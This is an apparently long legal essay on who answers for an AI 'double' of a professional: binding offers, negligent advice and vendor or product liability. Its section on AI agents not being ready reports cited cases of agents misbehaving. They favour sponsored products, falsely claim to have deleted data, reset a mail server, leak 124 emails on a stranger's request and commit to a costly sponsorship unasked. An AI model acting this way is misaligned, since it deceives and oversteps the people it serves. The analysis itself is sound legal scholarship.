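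Courts have been unsympathetic to users who blame their software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its website chatbot misinformed a passenger about a discount. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tribunal called this argument "remarkable". The case concerned careless misinformation, so it is a better precedent for the worker than for the visitor.

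In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a contract case before Singapore's highest court, trading programs had exchanged two cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate, and the trading platform, Quoine, had reversed the trades. The court held that the contracts stood. To decide whether one side had taken advantage of a mistake, it asked what that side's programmer had known, because a program has no knowledge of its own. One judge dissented. Blycha and colleagues think that attributing a programmer's intention to an algorithm becomes more strained as software departs further from what its operator contemplated, which is a reason for caution in applying *Quoine* to a double.

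A US federal appeals court reasoned similarly in August 2026, in Amazon's lawsuit over the shopping agent in Perplexity's Comet browser. It held that the user was probably the one accessing Amazon's computers, with the software's help. But Wu explains that the ruling concerned a computer-hacking law and depended on the software running on the user's own machine. A double on a platform such as Delphi's is more likely to run on the vendor's servers.

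Wu would instead ask for whom the software was acting. A provider that used the connection for its own projects would no longer be acting for the user, so the frolic would be the company's and not the software's. Suppose a vendor had secretly set its doubles to offer discounts to improve its sign-up figures. The lawyer would have a strong complaint against the vendor, but the visitor would still have received a letter in the lawyer's name.

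### The case that AI agents are not ready

Agency law expects each relationship to have an identifiable principal and agent. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, object that many parties shape what an AI agent does, including the company that trains the model, the company that hosts it, the developer of the application and the person typing. Riedl and Desai describe how OpenAI ranked such parties in its 2025 rules for its models. The platform's instructions came before the developer's, and the developer's came before the user's. A lawyer whose double runs on a vendor's platform may therefore be unable to see or overrule some of its instructions. (The argument that the companies behind the double are "shadow principals" comes later, with the case against vendors.)

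Cheong and colleagues also argue that software can't fulfil the duties that a legal agent owes a principal.

- *Loyalty* means putting the principal's interests first. In tests of 23 language models that Cheong and colleagues cite, most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents.
- *Disclosure* means telling the principal what they would want to know. One AI agent assured a researcher that it had deleted certain names from its memory, when they were still in the text it was working from.
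- *Care* means showing the competence normal for the role. Another AI agent reset an entire mail server to delete one email. Courts also have no settled professional standard for judging AI agents, as they do for brokers or surgeons.
- *Obedience* means following lawful instructions and staying within one's authority. AI agents miss instructions, and they also take them from the wrong people. One disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal data after someone other than its owner said the request was urgent.

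Haupt concedes that the threat of discipline can't improve an AI's behaviour, and Cheong and colleagues make the same point about liability. Software has no money, reputation or freedom to lose.

These are good reasons for a professional to hesitate before letting a double send out contracts, but weaker reasons to release the professional from a contract the double has already made. An agent owes loyalty and obedience to the principal, but third parties have never had to prove that the agent fulfilled those duties. Edison's booking agent exceeded his instructions, and the singers still won. Apparent authority exists largely to protect people from limits they couldn't know about.

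As with discipline, defenders can reply that liability only has to influence the lawyer, who can instruct the double to keep to a minimum fee. This works only if the double reliably follows the instruction, and the evidence on obedience gives some reason to doubt that. But the lawyer can also remove the double's ability to send letters.

Another reply concerns the software's lack of a mind. The law firm Jones Walker describes an argument by Gervais and Nay that courts should understand the legal intent of AI systems, which they call "phantom agents", by its function. Courts already infer intent from conduct and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds either. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a corporation's knowledge and intentions usually come from people who work for it, whereas nobody at the lawyer's practice decided to charge half price.

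The objection about many parties is the most serious, but a double is an easier case than most. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a related draft on Cheong's website, imagines a literary agency called LitAI that uses AI agents to pitch novice authors' books to publishers. The AI can't be a subagent (someone an agent appoints to help), because a subagent must be personally answerable to the principal. The draft concludes that the only plausible legal agent is LitAI, which would have to take full responsibility for the software. It also rejects the frolic exception, because software has no personal motives of the kind that take an employee off the job. The draft finds it more natural to treat all of the software's deviations as within the scope of employment.

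The lawyer is in roughly the same position as LitAI, the business that offers the service to the public. So even an argument against treating AI agents as legal agents can leave the professional fully responsible. But LitAI is a single company, so the example doesn't settle how a lawyer should share the cost with a separate vendor. Cheong and colleagues suggest that legislation could divide duties among the companies involved, as US investment law does for advisers, brokers and the firms that hold clients' assets.

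### Whether the half-price letter binds the lawyer

The letter probably binds the lawyer whichever theory a court prefers, and under either one the court will consider the deal from the visitor's side. If the double is a tool, the letter is the lawyer's own offer, and the court will ask how a reasonable person would have understood it. If the court applies the rules on apparent authority by analogy, it will ask whether the visitor reasonably believed that the double could offer that price.

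The visitor received the lawyer's standard form from the lawyer's email account, after a conversation that the lawyer had set up the double to have. This is much stronger evidence of apparent authority than the email address in *CSX*. The lawyer is also in a weaker position than Edison's company, which had at least told its agent about the limit. The lawyer would do no better under Australian law, according to Thomson Geer's *Agency reimagined* (2026), because internal limits on authority are irrelevant there unless someone has told the third party about them.

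The lawyer's best argument is that the half-price offer was a mistake. American courts can release someone from a contract made by mistake if the other side had reason to know of the error. A fee of $1 would be an obvious error, but half price is a believable discount, and a newcomer may not know what the lawyer usually charges. The argument would be stronger if the full fee appeared beside the chat window. It would be stronger still if the visitor had got the discount by falsely typing that the lawyer had approved it, because the visitor couldn't then claim to have reasonably believed the discount was genuine.

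The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act's rule on errors protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, so it could help a visitor who clicked the wrong box but not the lawyer. The lawyer may be able to stop acting for the visitor, within the conduct rules' limits on dropping a client, but that wouldn't entitle the lawyer to bill for the other half of the fee.

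### What a disclaimer would change

A general warning that the double is an AI and can make mistakes would probably not be enough. Visitors would read it as a reason to check facts, but few would take it to mean that a contract with a space for their signature is not a real offer.

A clear limit on the double's authority would work much better. The letter could state that no agreement exists until the lawyer countersigns. The visitor could not then reasonably believe that the double could close the deal, and the visitor's signature would be an offer that the lawyer could reject. The statement should be in the letter itself, because a court may give little weight to a website footer that the letter contradicts.

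The lawyer also has to act consistently with the limit. If the lawyer regularly starts work without countersigning, clients may reasonably treat the countersignature as a formality. A lawyer who reads the half-price letter and begins the case without objecting has probably accepted the price, despite the disclaimer.

A disclaimer that let the lawyer cancel any deal they came to regret would be much harder to defend. The deal would bind only the visitor, and agency law is meant to prevent that one-sided risk.

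## The view that people answer only for their own carelessness

Agency law does little for the worker who missed the deadline. The worker has to find a person who was careless, and people who hold the negligence view think that requirement is right. They argue that a lawyer should pay for the harm an AI double does only if the lawyer ran it badly, since lawyers have never guaranteed that their advice would turn out right. The rule also gives professionals a good reason to be careful.

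*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* sets out the view at length. Lavy, Munden and colleagues wrote this legal statement of about 130 pages for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group chaired by a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, which published it on 7 July 2026. It doesn't bind any court, but the taskforce claims that English judges directly adopted its earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*. Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the new statement doesn't cover the making of contracts by AI, so it can help with the missed deadline but not with the half-price letter.

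### Why nobody is vicariously liable for software

The taskforce starts from the fact that an AI system is not a legal person, so it can't owe anyone a duty or commit a legal wrong. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that nobody can be vicariously liable for the software, because it has no liability of its own to pass on. Employers still answer for their staff, so if a paralegal employed by the lawyer carelessly loaded an out-of-date table of deadlines into the double, the lawyer would have to pay for the mistake.

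This creates an awkward difference between employing a person and using software. If a human receptionist had given the careless answer, the lawyer would probably have had to pay for it even without being at fault. With a double, the worker must prove that the lawyer was careless, so replacing the receptionist saves the lawyer a salary and may also remove a liability.

Non-delegable duties, which the taskforce added to its final version after a public consultation, remove some of this difference. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* describes the taskforce's example of an NHS trust, a body that runs public hospitals, using another company's AI tool for diagnosis. If a fault in the tool harms a patient, the trust could be liable even if it took every reasonable step to keep patients safe. It would then have to seek a contribution from the developer.

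A lawyer's double is unlikely to give rise to a non-delegable duty. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) point out in *New tech old law part 2* that these duties are rare. The leading test comes from *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), about a pupil who suffered a brain injury during a school swimming lesson organised by an outside contractor. The UK Supreme Court reserved the duty mainly for people who depend on the defendant's care and have no control over how the defendant provides it. Patients and schoolchildren fit that description, but a worker typing a question into a website was free to ask someone else. *Woodland* also required the contractor to have been negligent, so it is unclear how the test applies when a carefully built tool fails.

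### How a professional can be careless with AI

If no contract settles the matter, the worker has to prove negligence. English courts judge professionals by the standard of a competent member of their profession. Under the *Bolam* test, named after a 1957 medical case, a professional is not negligent if a responsible body of colleagues would have done the same and their view withstands logical analysis. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) quotes the taskforce's conclusion that reasonable care with AI will be "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific". Courts will rely on expert witnesses and any guidance from the profession's regulator.

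The taskforce nevertheless says a professional is probably careless if they fail to investigate a new tool from an untested supplier, use it without understanding it well enough, or put a client's secrets into a system that doesn't protect them. Failing to oversee the output is also likely to be negligent. Hughes-Williams and Brain (2026), in *Legal statement on liability for AI harms*, mention the taskforce's example of a barrister who breaches the duty of care by leaving invented authorities in a court document.

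The careless act can come long before the harmful answer. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes that negligence may lie in decisions about design, testing and deployment. For the invented lawyer, the important evidence might concern the afternoon when they set up the double and decided it was ready.

Professionals can also be negligent for not using AI. The taskforce gives the example of a radiologist who misses a tumour that an effective AI system would have found. A&O Shearman says some have questioned this idea, because professionals normally use their own judgment to choose among suitable tools. The claim is strongest when the tool would make a large difference to the result. A lawyer whose double has a hundred conversations a day might be careless not to use software that picks out the ones about deadlines, but it would be unreasonable to call a lawyer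 negligent for having no double to talk to strangers at night.

### Careless words and the Air Canada case

The double's words caused the worker purely financial harm. Courts have long been wary of such claims because one careless remark can reach any number of people. The main exception is *negligent misstatement*, also called negligent misrepresentation. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) summarises the American version, which requires that someone failed to take reasonable care and supplied false information in the course of business to guide another person. The other person must also have justifiably relied on it and lost money as a result.

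The English rule comes from *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964). An advertising agency asked a bank whether one of the bank's customers was creditworthy, received a favourable reply, and lost money when the customer failed. The House of Lords decided that a bank could owe a duty of care in this situation, but the agency still lost because the bank had given its reply "without responsibility".

When a chatbot makes a statement, the court must also decide whose statement it is. The taskforce thinks a court will probably attribute the statement to a business that presents the chatbot as speaking with its authority. A provider is less likely to count as the speaker if it clearly labels the output as AI-generated and unreviewed. A double that answers in the lawyer's name and voice is closer to the first case, although a prominent warning would help the lawyer.

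The question arose in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which the Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in 2024. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights between Vancouver and Toronto. Moffatt read in a reply from the site's chatbot that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the reply linked to a web page with the opposite rule. Moffatt booked at full price, applied within the 90 days and got no refund, although an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot's reply had contained "misleading words".

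Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The famous claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity comes from the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, who was describing the effect of this argument. He replied that the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website".

Rivers decided the case on negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling them a service, and it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer, since customers shouldn't have to check one part of a website against another. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

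Writers on AI agents often use *Moffatt* to support a wider rule. Business Law Today, for example, takes it as a reminder that companies "remain liable for the actions of their AI tools". But Rivers didn't ask what authority the chatbot had or whether it was the airline's legal agent, and a company that proved it had taken reasonable care might have won. Air Canada offered no information about the nature of its chatbot, so Rivers had little evidence beyond the wrong answer and the web page that contradicted it. The legal scholar Steve Hedley warned soon afterwards that this was a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis (Hedley 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). The decision is weak authority against a professional who has thorough test records.

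### Blaming the software's autonomy

California's Assembly Bill 316, signed in October 2025, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, stress that the law is narrow. It creates no strict liability, and as Baker McKenzie also notes, defendants can still dispute causation, foreseeability and their share of the fault. The invented lawyer couldn't argue that the double had come up with "one year" by itself, but could still argue that they had tested it properly and had no reason to expect the mistake.

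Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, want courts to go further. They think AI can have legally relevant intentions without a mind, though they don't want it to become a legal person. They cite *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), in which a man signed a contract to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the contract because he had appeared serious to the buyer.

Gervais and Nay therefore separate an AI system's legal *status* from the *attribution* of its conduct to people, and both from *governance*, meaning regulation, insurance and the like. An AI agent can have no status and still do things that the law attributes to the person behind it. They call it a phantom because its effects are real but it can't bear responsibility. To decide when a court should treat its conduct as intentional, they suggest five factors:

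- how far it went beyond what a human had directed
- how persistently it pursued a goal
- whether its design encouraged people to rely on it
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- where and with whom its owner used it

The double would score highly on encouraging reliance, since people consult it for a particular lawyer's advice. But the worker only needs to prove carelessness, not that anyone intended the mistake. The more important disagreement is about attribution. Gervais and Nay count respondeat superior among the doctrines that can attribute an AI's conduct to a person, which could make the lawyer pay even if the lawyer wasn't careless. The taskforce rejects this because the software has committed no wrong. A court that followed Gervais and Nay would need some way to decide that the software's answer was wrongful.

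### Tool use, planning and drift

Yao classifies cases by how the person and the AI were working together when the harm occurred. In *tool use*, a human controls each step, as with a calculator, and ordinary rules apply. In *collaborative planning*, the human sets a goal and the AI chooses the means, or the AI recommends something and the human carries it out. In *autonomous drift*, the AI pursues an aim that nobody gave it. Yao would have courts examine the interaction log to see whether the harmful step was still a means to the human's goal.

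Yao's examples of collaborative planning include the case of Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao compares the agent with an independent contractor, since customers are usually not responsible for a contractor's careless methods. The developer, or the business that deployed the agent, might have to pay for letting it make large commitments without a spending limit or a request for confirmation. If Heyneman had knowingly given it blanket authority to spend, he might share the blame.

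Yao treats drift as a frolic, so the user would escape liability and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design. Strict liability goes well beyond negligence, and excusing the user conflicts with DeMott's view that the user of a malfunctioning program can't rely on the frolic exception. Yao presents the framework as a proposal for American law and acknowledges that nobody has tested it against court decisions.

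The framework is also hard to apply to a double because Yao assumes a single user, and here two people share that role. The lawyer sets the goals and the worker types the questions. The lawyer is more like a business that deploys an agent, so comparing the double to an independent contractor shouldn't excuse the lawyer. The double was doing its job when it gave the wrong deadline, so the error wasn't drift. Yao would probably treat the answer as a recommendation that a human followed, and ask whether the double had shown its sources and its uncertainty. Answering only "one year" would count against the people who designed and deployed the double, while an answer with a link to the official deadline would be easier to defend.

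### The wrong deadline as a negligence claim

To recover the $80,000, the worker must first show that the lawyer owed them a duty of care, although the two had never spoken and the worker had paid nothing. American courts can find a duty in such cases. In *Togstad v. Vesely* (1980), a woman asked a lawyer about medical treatment that had left her husband paralysed. The lawyer said he didn't think she had a case and didn't mention the two-year deadline for suing. The firm never billed her for the meeting, but Minnesota's highest court upheld an award of about $650,000 against it. The invented lawyer didn't meet the worker in person, but had set up the double to answer people with this kind of problem.

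Breach is the easiest part of the claim to prove. Any employment lawyer should expect people who have just lost their jobs to ask how long they have to take legal action. A competent one would test the double on that question or instruct it not to answer. The hypothetical lawyer also left the conversation unread for months while the mistake could still have been corrected.

The worker must then prove causation, usually by showing that the loss would not have happened *but for* the lawyer's carelessness. The worker tried to file in the eighth month, though the double had said they had a year, so they evidently meant to claim. The lawyer could argue that the worker would have put off filing anyway, but that would be hard to believe of someone who had bothered to ask about the deadline.

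Not knowing why the model produced "one year" matters less here because anyone can look up the right answer, though it matters more if the lawyer wants to blame the vendor. The Law Gazette reports the taskforce's warning that "liability gaps" may emerge where people can't prove the cause of an AI system's decision. Courts can draw inferences against a defendant who failed to keep records. If the lawyer's stale article and the vendor's careless search design both contributed, an English court might also accept that each "materially contributed" to the loss. The taskforce sees no reason in principle to exclude AI from that approach.

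Finally, the worker has to prove what the lost claim was worth. Suppose winning would have brought $80,000. American courts generally award the full amount if the worker would probably have won and nothing otherwise, so a worker with a 60 per cent chance of winning would get $80,000 and one with a 40 per cent chance would get nothing. English courts usually put a value on the lost chance, so they would award about $48,000 for a 60 per cent chance and $32,000 for a 40 per cent chance.

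The lawyer might ask for a reduction because the worker never checked the deadline elsewhere. If a court thought the worker was a quarter to blame, it would cut the $80,000 to $60,000. That would be harsher than the reduction in the taskforce's own example, where someone follows an AI's driving route despite knowing that it is dangerous. The worker had no reason to doubt the answer.

### If the lawyer had been careful

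Now suppose the lawyer had tested the double on several hundred questions, including dozens about deadlines, and it had answered them all correctly. The lawyer had also kept the corpus up to date and read a sample of conversations every week. The double still told the worker "one year", and that conversation wasn't in the sample.

On the negligence view, the worker may get nothing from the lawyer. Clyde & Co makes the same point about doctors. If a doctor reasonably relied on an AI tool whose output was wrong, the defence will argue there was no breach of duty, and the patient may have to pursue the tool's developer or supplier. England's strict liability for defective products wouldn't help the worker, because it generally doesn't cover software supplied on its own, and it concerns injury, death and damage to private property, not a lost legal claim.

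Defenders can say that negligence has always worked this way. A doctor doesn't have to compensate a patient for harm that no doctor could reasonably have prevented. This is a fair argument, but it doesn't explain why even a careful lawyer would have had to pay for a receptionist's careless mistake but not for the same mistake by an AI agent. The worker loses the same $80,000 in both cases and had no say in whether the lawyer used a receptionist or an AI agent.

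The strongest reply is that professional duties may be stricter than this version of the case assumes. The outcome depends on which conduct the court examines. If the court asks whether the lawyer ran the double carefully, the test results are a good defence. But if it treats the double's answer as the lawyer's own advice, it will ask whether a competent employment lawyer would have told the worker that they had a year. A competent lawyer would have known the deadline or looked it up, so months of careful testing would be irrelevant.

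Recent English authority gives this reply some support. According to Gatehouse Chambers' *The ghost in the machine*, the court in *Ayinde v Haringey* held that lawyers must check AI-generated research against authoritative sources, and the solicitors' conduct code makes them accountable for work that others do on their behalf. The law firm SHMA adds that the solicitor is responsible whether the information came from an AI platform, a textbook or a colleague. But the lawyers in these examples had a chance to check the material before using it. The invented lawyer had designed the service to send answers straight to clients, and so could not check them first.

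A court could decide that this design was itself the breach. Reading a weekly sample is a poor substitute for checking advice before the client receives it, and doing something carefully hardly counts as taking care if competent lawyers would not do it at all. From January, California's ban on delegating legal practice to AI would make it easier for a court there to reach that conclusion. No equivalent rule applies to business coaches. If a coach tested and monitored a double just as thoroughly, and it gave a client disastrous advice about pricing, the client would have much more trouble proving negligence.

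## The view that the vendor should answer

A client who gets nothing from a careful professional will probably turn to the company that built the double's platform. On this view, the client should be able to start there. The vendor designed the software, usually chose the general-purpose model it runs on, and collects a fee for the double. It can also correct a fault in thousands of doubles with one update, while a lawyer or coach can do little more than give their own double a new instruction or switch it off.

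### Shadow principals

The legal scholar Christina Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that an AI agent does not work only for its user, because the companies that design, build and market it continue to influence what it does. Lee calls these companies *shadow principals*. Their influence is persistent and extensive, and the user can't see much of it, but it is incomplete because the user gives instructions too. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, had already used the phrase for a wider group that included platform providers and advertisers.

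In an example from Riedl and Desai, a shopper tells an AI agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and $450, and chooses the more expensive offer because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The shopper may be pleased to have spent less than $500, and never learns about the cheaper offer. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* explains that a developer can arrange this through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the shopper never sees.

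A double's vendor could use the system prompt in the same way. If the vendor earned a commission on every signed engagement letter, it might tell its doubles to press visitors to sign, and neither the lawyer nor the client would see the instruction.

Agency law has no good term for the vendor's role here. The vendor isn't the double's principal in the ordinary sense, because the double claims to act for the lawyer and the visitor believes it. Nor is the vendor a *coprincipal*, as two siblings are when they hire the same estate agent to sell a house, because the lawyer never agreed to share the double. Lee complains that courts therefore have no clear basis for imposing on developers certain duties that would protect users and third parties.

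Lee would keep agency law but rework its duties, including the duty of loyalty, to account for the shadow principals. Software can't owe anyone loyalty, so in practice the duty would have to fall on the companies.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) lists what loyalty forbids a human agent to do, and most of the list makes sense for a vendor. An agent may not profit from the principal's transactions, which would rule out a secret commission on engagement letters. An agent may not help the other side, so the vendor couldn't let an employer's double use what the worker had told the lawyer's double. The ban on misusing confidential information would stop the vendor from training a new product on clients' conversations without permission. The ban on helping the principal's competitors is harder to apply, because a platform makes its money by hosting those competitors.

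Kolt also discusses ways to enforce the duty. The law might require AI agents to tell users about possible conflicts of interest, or it might presume disloyalty unless the agent could justify its actions. No rule now requires companies to disclose such conflicts, according to *Designing Loyalty* (2026), a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI). The brief recommends a duty of loyalty for both developers and deployers of consumer agents, particularly in higher-stakes fields such as finance and health care. The lawyer is a deployer, so this version would bind the lawyer as well as the vendor.

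However, a vendor can be perfectly loyal to the lawyer and still supply a double that gives the lawyer's clients bad advice. The double's answer to the worker, "one year", was a mistake and served no hidden purpose.

### Why incentives and monitoring may fail

Kolt thinks AI agents often fail in this way. The usual methods of controlling human agents assume that the agent might be lazy or selfish, so principals offer commissions and threaten dismissal. Neither works on software, which has nothing to lose, and programming it to care about its own money would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent. A bonus also can't help an agent that lacks the competence to do the job. Kolt's example is a customer service agent that misstates its company's policy because the situation is unfamiliar.

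Monitoring has limits too. People often hire an expert because they lack the expertise themselves, so they can't fully check the expert's work. AI agents are even harder to check because they work very fast and fail in unexpected ways. A company could use other AI agents to monitor them, but Kolt warns that those agents may have the same weaknesses. Even when monitoring finds a problem, somebody still has to correct it.

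This suggests that legal pressure might work on the vendor, because a company cares about money and reputation even if its software doesn't. It doesn't prove that the vendor should pay. Kolt also notes that developers can make agents record their activities in detail, and that researchers can run experiments on AI agents that they couldn't run on people. A vendor that rents its model from another company has less of this knowledge than the developers Kolt has in mind, but it still knows far more than the lawyer about how its own platform works.

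### Software as a defective product

Product liability would let an injured client sue a vendor without proving that it was careless. In the United States, according to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), anyone harmed by a defective product can bring a claim, and liability can reach anyone in the supply chain. American law recognises three sorts of defect, which might look like this in a double:

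- A *design defect* affects every item made to the plan. The platform lets all its doubles answer legal questions that their corpora don't cover.
- A *manufacturing defect* is a departure from the plan. A failed upload drops half of one lawyer's articles.
- A *warning defect* is a lack of adequate instructions. The vendor knows that its doubles often get dates wrong and doesn't tell their owners.

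Product liability is supposed to be strict, but in design and warning cases many American courts ask whether the maker could reasonably have done better. That brings back much of the argument about whether the maker was careless.

The client also has to show that the double is a product, because if it is a service, the client will usually have to prove negligence. American courts have not settled the matter for software. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, ate what they had picked and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to treat the ideas in the book as a product. It contrasted them with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might be a product too. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida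 let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI continue so far as they concerned the design of its app, not the ideas expressed in it.

The wrong deadline is close to that line. The words "one year" resemble a mistake in the mushroom book, but the platform's failure to stop the double from guessing is a matter of design. Even a court that treated the error as a design problem would probably not award the $80,000, because American product liability generally covers injury and property damage, not purely financial loss.

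### The European directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive 2024/2853) treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's own device or in the cloud. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* confirms. Doubles already on sale by then stay under the 1985 rules, unless a later update or the AI's continued learning changes them so substantially that they count as new products.

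An injured person doesn't have to prove fault, and may be able to claim against several parties:

- The *manufacturer* includes the developer of an AI system, which would normally mean the vendor.
- The maker of a defective *component*, such as the general-purpose model, is also liable. It escapes if it can prove that the fault lay in the vendor's design or instructions.
- If the manufacturer is outside the EU, its *importer* or its authorised representative in the EU is liable too.
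- A person also counts as a manufacturer if they present themselves as one by putting their name, trademark or other distinguishing feature on the product.

The rule about names could apply to the professional, because a lawyer's double carries the lawyer's name and often their face and voice. According to the directive's preamble, someone who puts their name on a product gives the impression of being involved in making it or "assuming responsibility for it". The lawyer could reply that the name identifies whom the double imitates, not who made it, but many clients would still have that impression. If a court rejected the lawyer's reply, a law that supporters of vendor liability might welcome would also make the lawyer strictly liable, however carefully they had tested the double.

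The client can claim the full amount from any liable party and leave the parties to work out their shares. The vendor can't reduce what it owes the client by showing that the lawyer failed to read the conversations, and it can't rely on a liability cap in its terms of service. It also can't make a dangerous product safe by listing everything that might go wrong.

The directive also makes defects easier to prove. If a claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes the product was defective if the company refuses. If the evidence is too technical for the claimant to prove a defect or its effect even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that the defect or the causal link was likely, and the company can try to rebut it.

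None of this helps the worker in the invented case. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used professionally. It excludes *pure economic loss*, meaning money lost without any of those harms. So a client can't use it to recover the value of a missed legal claim or to make a coach's vendor pay for disastrous pricing advice.

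A patient would have a stronger claim than the worker. If a doctor's double recommends a dangerous dose and the patient spends a month in hospital, the patient can claim lost wages under the directive because they result from an injury. The worker would have to rely on national contract or negligence law, which the directive leaves in place.

### Workday and the rejected applicants

A federal court in California has allowed a case against a software vendor on a different theory. Derek Mobley, an African American man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software screens applicants for employers. He got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Mobley sued Workday for race, age and disability discrimination. Workday argued that the federal laws he relied on didn't apply to a software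 vendor.

Those laws define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that a vendor could be such an agent if employers had handed it a task they traditionally did themselves, such as rejecting candidates. It made no difference that Workday did the task with software. Lin contrasted Workday, whose tools allegedly recommended some candidates and rejected others, with a company that sells spreadsheets. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, the seller isn't the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet plays no part in deciding whom to hire.

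Lin was worried about a gap in the law. At a hearing, she asked what would happen if a vendor secretly built its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that nobody could sue the employers for intentional discrimination unless the employers knew about this. Lin wrote that if the vendor was not liable as an agent, it appeared that nobody would be liable.

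This theory treats Workday, not its software, as the agent. This avoids the main difficulty with treating an AI agent as a legal agent, because a company can agree to act for someone and can pay damages.

The 2024 order didn't establish that Workday had discriminated. Lin was deciding whether the case could continue, so she assumed Mobley's factual allegations were true. She also dismissed his claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated on purpose. In May 2025 she preliminarily certified a collective action over age discrimination, which allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join.

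In March 2026 the court let claims of *disparate impact* proceed, meaning claims that a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it to, according to Mealey's *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt* (2026). In June Lin also allowed claims under California's discrimination law, even for applicants in other states, according to MLex's *US judge finds Workday must face Calif. discrimination claims* (2026). Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that Workday allegedly designs and operates the tools from California. HR Dive reports that Lin also revived a disability claim by a plaintiff who has asthma and has survived cancer. These rulings do not decide whether Workday's tools discriminated.

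This reasoning applies fairly well to a double. Telling clients how long they have to sue is a traditional part of a lawyer's job, and a platform that composes the answer does much more of that job than a spreadsheet would. But Lin was applying a statute's definition, so unless another statute treats a lawyer's agents as lawyers, the worker could use *Mobley* only as an analogy. Mobley also alleged that the same fault affected him at one employer after another, whereas a double's mistake may come from one lawyer's articles.

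### Google's summaries and Character.AI's clinicians

A German court ruled in June 2026 that Google is responsible for its AI summaries, which its software writes from other people's web pages. A double's vendor also supplies software that writes new sentences from someone else's material, so the ruling weakens the excuse that the vendor merely passes on what the professional wrote. But Google offers the summaries as part of its own search service, while a double's replies appear in the lawyer's name. The vendor could therefore argue that it is more like a company that supplies software to Google.

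Pennsylvania has taken action against Character.AI over chatbots that posed as clinicians. A made-up clinician has no licence for the state to suspend, so the company is the obvious target. If the chatbot is a real doctor's double, regulators can pursue the doctor. Pennsylvania's approach would be more useful if an unlicensed coach's double started claiming to be a therapist, because the coach has no licence to lose and the vendor may be able to block such claims on every double it hosts.

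### What the vendor can say in its defence

Vendors can reasonably say that they don't know employment law or medicine and that their customers do. A start-up that hosts AI doubles of lawyers, doctors and fitness coaches can't employ experts to check what each double says.

But a vendor can do a good deal about bad answers without any legal knowledge. It can make doubles decline questions that the corpus doesn't cover, show clients the date of the article behind an answer, and alert the owner when a conversation mentions a deadline. The vendor would then be answering for how its platform works, which it understands. Its advertising may also weaken the defence, because a vendor that promises no hallucinations, as Delphi did, has little basis for objecting when a lawyer believes that promise.

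The vendor can also point out that the professional chose the corpus and how to use the double. The invented lawyer could have used it only for drafting, but opened it to strangers and connected an email account. This is a good reason for the lawyer to bear some of the responsibility, but a weaker reason to excuse the vendor entirely, because the lawyer could choose only from the options the platform offered. If the vendor offers no setting that holds a letter until the lawyer approves it, the lawyer has to do without that protection or use another product.

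The model developer is more remote still, because it has never seen the lawyer's corpus and sells the same model to businesses of every kind. American law generally does not hold a component maker liable if the component was sound and the maker took no part in designing the finished product. The European directive similarly protects the maker when the fault lies in someone else's design. The developer would be easier to blame if it had concealed a known fault or advertised the model as a safe source of legal advice.

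A professional who builds directly on a model, as Jeremy Allaire did, makes the design decisions a vendor normally would, and so takes on much of the responsibility this view assigns to a vendor.

### Where "one year" came from

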